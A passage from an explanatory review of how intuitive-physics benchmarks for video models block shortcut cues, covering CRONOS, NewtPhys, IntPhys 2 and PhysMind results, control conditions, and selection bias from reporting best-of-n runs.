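Gemini's score on Random Walk rose to 75.7 per cent when the prompt hinted that counting was enough. Its failure on 3-Cups may mean that it can count events but not track a hidden object through them, or it may not have learned which sound meant which swap. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect a similar problem in AVJ-WM, which tended to expect any sound it had already heard instead of the one that matched the event. A version with spoken or written instructions, such as "swap left and middle", would separate the two explanations.

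### When motion reveals mass or friction

In Physion++, objects that look alike can differ in mass, friction, elasticity or softness, so appearance doesn't determine what will happen. The first part of each video shows how the objects behave, and the model must use this to predict a later event.

For example, suppose a puck slides at 2 metres per second and stops after 1 metre. Friction stops it over a distance

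d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its starting speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. At 3 metres per second, the same puck will travel (3/2)² = 2.25 times as far, or 2.25 metres. Someone who assumes that distance grows in proportion to speed will predict 1.5 metres. A target 2 metres away would therefore separate the two methods.

Physion++ blocks appearance as a cue, but a system might still use rules of thumb about motion, such as assuming that whatever moved easily before will move easily again, which is often right. Physion++ found that models with ordinary training did not learn to infer these hidden properties by themselves. Models that represented objects explicitly tended to do better, but all the models tested were far behind people, and their predictions correlated poorly with people's.

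*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports a more encouraging but informal result on mass. Its model, BabyZWM, predicted that a heavier object would push a lighter one away, and that a lighter object would come to rest against a heavier one. Both predictions used the same scene, so the difference can't come from which objects were present. But the model could have inferred weight from size or appearance, the cue that Physion++ removes. The paper gives only a few examples and says a rigorous test would need a different interface.

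### Changing the view but not the event

A model that uses causal structure should also keep the same judgement when only appearance changes. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) applies this criterion to video generators. It simulates falls, collisions and objects passing behind others, then changes the camera position, the surroundings, the kind of object or its colour. Because one opening frame may allow several outcomes, it compares each generated video with three physically valid versions and uses the best match.

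Their sensitivity measure shows how much such a change affects the quality of the generated video:

sensitivity = average difference between variants / average difference between random seeds

Suppose a quality measure is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 from three camera positions. The pairwise differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. If rerunning the generators with new random seeds typically changes the measure by 0.1, the sensitivity is 2.

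Changing the camera position had a large effect on every generator, even though it doesn't change the physics. Changes in appearance had the smallest effect overall, which is evidence against the idea that current generators depend mainly on an object's colour. Begiristain and colleagues interpret the viewpoint effect as a sign that the models rely on visual statistics specific to particular views. But some views are also harder to generate, because objects look smaller or move differently across the picture.

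Low sensitivity doesn't prove physical understanding, since a generator that produced equally bad videos in every condition would have a sensitivity of zero. In practice, more successful generators were usually less sensitive (rank correlation −0.87). The success rate also needs care because, as the table shows, a video succeeds only if it passes every quality check, including several that have little to do with physics.

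| Generator | Physical plausibility (0–1) | Appearance stability (0–1) | Successful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 36% |
| Cosmos3-Super, five opening frames | 0.92 | 0.54 | 30% |
| Cosmos3-Super, one opening frame | 0.91 | 0.50 | 19% |
| Wan2.2 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 20% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 6% |

Cosmos3-Super rarely failed the plausibility check but often failed to keep an object's appearance stable, so its 30 per cent result does not measure how often it gets the physics right. The plausibility score comes from a vision-language model answering a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and models used this way miss many errors that people notice.

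CRONOS makes it harder for a model to succeed just because it has learned one familiar view or object. But a generator could still use familiar motion as a cue, since a rolling object that reaches an edge always falls in these scenes, and do well by producing the usual outcome every time. Detecting this would require scenes where a small change in the cause reverses the outcome, such as adding a second table level with the first so that the object keeps rolling.

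### Removing the answer from the language

ImplausiBench tries to word its multiple-choice questions so that a model can't find the answer from the text alone. Existing video-language models did poorly on it, and further training on a balanced set of plausible and implausible videos helped.

The benchmark removes the verbal clue but leaves a visual one, because its plausible videos are real recordings and its implausible ones come from video generators. A model could learn to answer by detecting generated textures or flicker, regardless of what the objects do. A fairer comparison would use generated videos for both categories, or make both with the same simulator.

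In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) ask models about physical quantities and events instead of whether a scene is plausible. They placed scanned objects in three-dimensional reconstructions of real places and simulated how the objects fell, collided and deformed. Because the simulator records every force, they could generate 141,000 questions with known answers. A model chooses from four options to answer, for example, what an object's mass is or which of two collisions happened first.

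The largest model from each family typically scored between 25 and 35 per cent; random guessing would score 25. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 did best, and one open model, InternVL2.5-78B, came close to them. Questions about objects that had gone out of view were among the hardest, and the open models in this comparison averaged 27.2 per cent on them. Models were much better at naming a material (42.6 per cent) than at estimating properties such as density (23.6 to 34.0 per cent).

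To test whether the models used the picture, Cavada and colleagues covered the object each question was about. Of 31 models, 12 did better with the object hidden. The researchers conclude that these models can rely on language alone, for example by recalling what a board game usually weighs.

The count of 12 is weaker evidence than it appears, because about 15 or 16 of the 31 models would improve slightly by chance if hiding the object made no difference to any of them. The size of each model's change matters more than its direction. Still, a model that performs as well without the object as with it can't be getting its answer from that object.

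Questions about changed scenes were meant to make recall less useful. One asks whether two objects would still collide if the first had started a metre further ahead. Models did about as well on these as on ordinary questions, or slightly better, except when gravity was reduced to a tenth of Earth's. These scores are encouraging only if the correct answers differ often enough from what happened in the original scenes, as the shortcut in CLEVRER's counterfactual questions shows.

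In NewtPhys, recognizing an event is not enough, because a model must also estimate amounts. The model can still use an object's name as a cue, though, because the simulated masses and materials stay fairly close to real ones. Giving two identical-looking objects very different masses, as Physion++ does, would remove that cue.

Cavada and colleagues also trained small decoders to read forces from the features of ten frozen vision models. With normal gravity, DINO's average error in force strength was 14.9 on their scale. When the strength of gravity varied, this error rose to 33.3, though the error in direction did not increase. Errors in strength also rose for the other models. But every training video used Earth's gravity, so the decoders could fit the training data without working out gravity's strength from how fast things fell. The result shows that the decoders learned a shortcut, but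 the underlying features may still contain the information.

### Rebuilding the scene as a simulation

VisPhyWorld, a 2026 test, requires a model to turn a video into code for a physics simulator. Running the code produces a new video to compare with the original. A lucky guess of "yes" or a reaction to odd pixels doesn't help the model, because it must specify where the objects are, how fast they move and what properties they have. Current models generally described the scenes well but had trouble inferring physical parameters and reproducing consistent motion.

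However, the simulator can make a model look better than it is. If the model places a ball above a table and switches on gravity, the simulator will make the ball fall and stop at the surface, even if the model would not have predicted either. A model could also reproduce the video by copying the motion frame by frame, without any physics in the code.

Researchers can check for copying by deleting the table from the code and running the program again. The ball should fall to the floor, but in a copied animation it would still stop in mid-air. To find out whether the model itself understands the change, they would have to ask for its prediction before running the program.

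## What does a shortcut-resistant test require?

Each redesigned benchmark blocks some cues and leaves others open. Building one small test from start to finish shows what it takes to block several at once. The falling sphere that Hristov and colleagues used is a good starting point, because their videos separate the sphere's path from the platform that makes the path possible or impossible. The test combines three factors:

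- Path: the sphere stops at the height of the platform or falls past it.
- Support: the platform is solid or has a gap under the sphere.
- Appearance: the scene has its original colours or different ones throughout.

This gives eight videos. The four with the same colours form a set of two pairs. The videos in a pair show the same platform and differ only in the sphere's path. In the impossible video of each pair, the sphere either falls through the solid platform or stops over the gap.

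The table shows how four imaginary systems would score. The first guesses, and the second always rates stopping as more surprising. The third responds only to the colours and picks at random when two videos tie. The fourth checks whether a solid surface lies under the sphere.

| Strategy | Pairs right | Both pairs of a set right | Both pairs right in both colour versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 6% |
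| Trajectory cue | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Appearance cue | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Support relation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each pair is scored separately, every strategy except using the support relation gets 50 per cent. If a set counts only when both its pairs are right, the trajectory cue gets zero, because the answer that is right over the gap is wrong over the solid platform. Guessing gets ½ × ½ = 25 per cent of sets right. The appearance cue also gets 25 per cent, but only because a coin toss breaks its ties, and it would get zero if ties counted as errors.

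Adding cues together doesn't help. Suppose that a system's surprise is t + s + c, where t depends on the path, s on the platform and c on the colours. Both videos in a pair have the same s and c, so only t matters. To pass, the system would need

solid platform: t(fall) > t(stop)

gap: t(stop) > t(fall)

No values of t satisfy both. Random noise can still let the system get a few sets right. If noise reverses the trajectory cue's answer in 10 per cent of pairs, the system gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of sets right. Independent noise can never raise this above 25 per cent, so a set score well above 25 per cent means that the system's response to the path depends on the platform.

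That dependence could still come from a crude visual rule, such as reacting whenever the sphere's outline overlaps a solid shape. A third kind of platform, solid but placed behind the sphere's path, would test this. The outlines would overlap in the picture, but the sphere would never touch the platform, so it could fall past but couldn't stop there.

### Both right, one right or both wrong

A set score can hide partial success, as results on Physion++ show. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that turns a video into a runnable simulation. In each matched pair, the objects start the prediction phase in the same positions but differ in a hidden mechanical property, and so in whether they make contact. PhysMind was right on 59.6 per cent of single trials and on both trials in 27.1 per cent of pairs. These two figures determine the rest:

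| Result for a pair | PhysMind | Guessing | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 27.1% | 25% | 0% |
| One right | 65.1% | 50% | 100% |
| Both wrong | 7.8% | 25% | 0% |

The two trials in a pair need opposite answers, so a model that gets only one right has given the same answer to both. PhysMind did this in about two thirds of pairs, which means the hidden property made no difference to its answer in those pairs. When its answers differed, both were right more than three times as often as both were wrong, whereas guessing would make those outcomes equally likely. PhysMind evidently used the property in some scenes, although its set score is only 2 points above chance. Researchers should therefore report how often a model gets both trials right, only one right, and neither right.

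### Controls and their limits

Crossing the factors deals with the path and the colours. Other cues require separate controls.

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Differences that random features pick up | Anything learned from video, such as the usual direction of motion |
| Simple pixel and motion statistics | Overall colour, brightness and amount of change | Cues that these statistics don't measure |
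| Single frames | The look of one moment | Cues that need two or more moments |
| Shuffled frames | Comparing frames regardless of order, if accuracy falls to chance | Typical motion, which also depends on order |
| Irrelevant appearance changes | Reliance on the colours, textures or views that changed | Any aspect of appearance that stayed the same |
| Fixed threshold on new scenes | Success that depends on a matched partner or on one setting | Cues that the old and new scenes share |
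| Scoring at the violation | Prediction errors elsewhere in the picture | Cues at the violation itself, such as an abrupt change |

The closest untrained control is the model's own starting weights. Xu and Cai saved these for the model they trained on children's head-camera videos. Training raised that model's local accuracy on IntPhys only from about 50 per cent to the mid-50s.

Researchers also need to fix the direction of the score in advance. Hristov and colleagues did not allow themselves to reverse it for either platform. Reversing it for the solid platform would have raised its accuracy there from 8 to 92 per cent, close to the 88 per cent over the gap. A score that ignores the platform would then have appeared about 90 per cent accurate on both.

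Scoring at the violation usually requires someone to mark where it happens. Villar-Corrales and colleagues avoid this labeling in IntPhys-X by weighting each part of the prediction based on how much the two answer options differ there. Because some audio, such as silence, is easy to predict whatever the video shows, they also correct for general difficulty by measuring how much the model's error in predicting the sound changes when they hide the video.

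### How much can luck add?

A guesser's score on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(0.25 / n). On the 506 pairs in the main set of IntPhys 2, this is 2.2 percentage points. Reporting the best of several runs adds to the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of two or more independent scores from the same distribution is higher on average than a single score, provided that the scores vary at all. For 12 runs with roughly normal scores, the best is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean:

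50 + 1.63 × 2.2 = 53.6 per cent

Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings, and reported each model's best run separately for the whole main set and for each level of difficulty. These are their pairwise accuracies beside the average for the best of 12 independent guessers:

| Part of IntPhys 2 | Pairs (approx.) | Standard error | Best of 12 guessers | V-JEPA | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | Cosmos |
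|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main set | 506 | 2.2 | 53.6% | 53.8% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| Hard | 255 | 3.1 | 55.1% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
| Medium | 200 | 3.5 | 55.8% | 53.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Easy | 50 | 7.1 | 61.5% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

On the full main set, V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored almost exactly what would be expected from the best of 12 guessers. But repeated runs of one model on the same videos are not independent. On the easy level, none of VideoMAEv2's 12 runs exceeded 46 per cent, and the chance of that would have been about two in a million if the runs had been independent guesses. The runs must have shared many of their errors, or the model was consistently wrong on some of these scenes.

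Selection bias is smaller when runs are correlated. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which examines the same problem in automated machine learning, explains that noise shared by all the runs shifts their scores together, so it does not affect which run scores highest. Only the independent noise inflates the result. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 12 guessers would average 51.8 per cent on the main set. The shared noise remains in the reported score, which can therefore be a couple of points too high or too low by chance.

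In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) studied 448 procedures for selecting language models and classifiers. For a fixed number of test items, testing every candidate on the same items overstated the winner's performance much less than testing each candidate on a separate set. Using the same videos for every run is therefore good practice, though it doesn't remove the bias.

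V-JEPA 2's 57.5 per cent is harder to explain by luck. The best of 12 independent guessers would score that high only about once in 200 tests. Bordes and colleagues also took the best of up to six context lengths where they could, which may have increased the number of attempts, and they warn that taking a maximum raises noisy scores. On the held-out set, they ran each model only once, with the settings that had worked best on the main set, and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 per cent. With 172 pairs, a guesser would do at least that well about once in 20 tests. Together, the two results suggest that V-JEPA 2 responds weakly to something in the videos, which could be the physics or a cue.

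Guessing is more likely to produce a high score on the benchmark's smaller subsets. Only 68 pairs test continuity with a moving camera, so the best of 12 guessers would score 59.9 per cent on them on average. V-JEPA 2 scored 75.0 per cent. Bordes and colleagues advise caution about results on subsets this small, but luck is unlikely to explain this one. If four models each guessed their way through eight such subsets 12 times independently, a score that high would appear in only about one in 100 repeats of the whole exercise. This is a reason to test the model on new scenes of the same kind, where a cue specific to the original scenes would stop working.

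The number of pairs can be misleading if many are nearly the same. Song and colleagues estimate that a sample of 200 questions from a typical video benchmark is only as varied as 32 distinct ones. They measure diversity, not statistical independence, but if the 200 questions were only as informative as 32 independent ones, the standard error would be 8.8 points instead of 3.5. Hristov and colleagues guard against this by keeping all versions of a scene together when they calculate uncertainty.

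### Choosing settings on separate data

Selection bias grows with the number of settings tried. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), choosing the best setting and reporting its score on the same data inflated the score by 1.5 points with 3 settings and 4.0 points with 50. A comparison between two systems scored this way is "partly measuring who searched harder". Choosing the setting on some items and reporting its score on others almost eliminated the bias.

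For the sphere test, this leads to four rules:

1. Choose the frame rate, context length, layer, threshold and direction of the score on separate development scenes.
2. Fix the test scenes and the main comparisons before scoring any of them.
3. Run the chosen version once on the test scenes and report that score, whatever it is.
4. Keep some test scenes private, with types of event that don't appear in the development set.

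Hristov and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They fixed all the test scenes before rendering or scoring them, and widened their confidence intervals to account for four main comparisons. Villar-Corrales and colleagues decided which scoring methods to consider for their IntPhys-X world model, and how to choose among them, before calculating any test results.

The development set must also be large enough to compare settings reliably. The five debug scenes in IntPhys 2 contain only ten distinct pairs, which gives a standard error of 16 points, so chance would largely determine which settings looked best. A poor choice could make a capable model look weak, though it wouldn't inflate the test score. Poor settings may be one reason V-JEPA 2 scored lower on the main set when Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose its settings on the debug scenes, but less selection bias would also lower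 the score.

### Control against realism

The more tightly researchers control a test, the less it resembles the video that models learned from. Hristov and colleagues used a narrow range of scenes, which makes their comparison clean, but a model may fail because it handles rendered spheres badly.

IntPhys-X shows how much this can matter, because it includes both rendered and recorded clips. In its Sync task, a system matches a video to the soundtrack whose impacts coincide with the visible ones. In Count, it matches the number of impacts. The table shows accuracy averaged over matching video to sound and sound to video:

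| | Sync, recorded | Sync, rendered | Count, recorded | Count, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| JEP-AV, size L | 78% | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76% | 55% | 78% | 56% |
| AVJ-WM | 88% | 44% | 81% | 48% |

People did equally well on both kinds of clip, so the rendered ones are no harder for them. AVJ-WM would seem unable to match sound and vision if the benchmark contained only rendered clips. Villar-Corrales and colleagues point out that it learned from natural video, which makes the rendered clips unfamiliar to it. JEP-AV, whose features AVJ-WM uses, did well on both kinds, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

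Recorded video has the opposite weakness, because nobody can film a ball passing through a solid table, and two recordings of the same event always differ in more than the intended way. A sensible compromise is to use simulation for the crossed comparison and recordings to check that the model can handle the same objects and motions in ordinary video.

### Memory, leaked tests and unknown cues

Hiding the moment of contact behind a screen would remove cues such as overlapping outlines, but the system would then have to remember the platform. To separate memory problems from other problems, researchers can show the same event with the platform always visible, hidden for half a second, and hidden for five seconds. A system that fails only after the long delay has a memory problem, while one that fails even with the platform in view has a different problem, which could be with physics or with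 identifying the objects.

*PhysMind* checks for the second possibility by covering the two relevant objects in red and yellow throughout the video and telling the models what the colours mean. Gemini 3 Flash improved modestly overall, while the single-trial accuracy of three other models stayed the same or fell by up to 1.6 points. Trouble identifying the objects therefore doesn't explain those three models' errors.

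Public test videos can also end up in training data. Bordes and colleagues publish the videos in their held-out set but withhold the answers. This stops a model from learning the answers, but a prediction model trained on the impossible videos may later give them lower surprise scores. Comparing scores on public and held-out scenes can reveal memorized answers only if the effect is large. For pairwise accuracies near chance, the difference between the hard level and the held-out set has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be sampling error.

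Bordes and colleagues rendered their whole dataset in an hour, so an evaluator could produce a new private set of videos for every test. Inventing new situations takes more work, and Bordes and colleagues had to do it by hand. They kept the dataset small partly because more versions of the same scenes would have added little variety.

A cue that nobody has thought of is the hardest to control. *IntPhys* (2018) varied its scenes at random so that a system couldn't succeed by watching only certain frames or parts of the screen, but a change in image noise went unreported until 2026. Random variation could not remove this cue, because every impossible video still joined two renderings.

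Making every video in the same way would prevent many such artefacts. In the sphere test, stopping the sphere over a gap requires overriding the simulator's physics, so researchers should script the sphere's path in the possible videos too. They can then look for remaining cues by covering the sphere and the platform and training a classifier on the rest of each video. If it can still identify the impossible videos, there is a cue in the background or the rendering. If it can't, there may still be a cue that a more powerful classifier would find.

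### What can a pass show?

Song and colleagues express the remaining evidence as a subtraction:

residual = model's accuracy − chance − best shortcut's margin over chance

If a model scores 85 per cent, chance is 50 and the best shortcut reaches 60, the residual is the 25-point gap between the model and the shortcut. They stress that a positive residual "rules out only the shortcuts tested". It also doesn't show how the model got those 25 points. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* makes the similar point that a benchmark score alone doesn't fully separate sensitivity to physical structure from a general ability to model how videos change over time.

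Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of the sets right in the sphere test, including sets with new colours and cameras and with a platform behind the sphere. Its judgement then depends on whether a solid platform lies under the sphere, and neither the path nor the colours can explain the result. This conclusion covers spheres and platforms like those in the test, but not a cup balanced on the edge of a table, where support depends on the centre of mass. If the system also judged cups, books and ladders correctly with the same settings, a visual rule specific to spheres and platforms could no longer explain its success.
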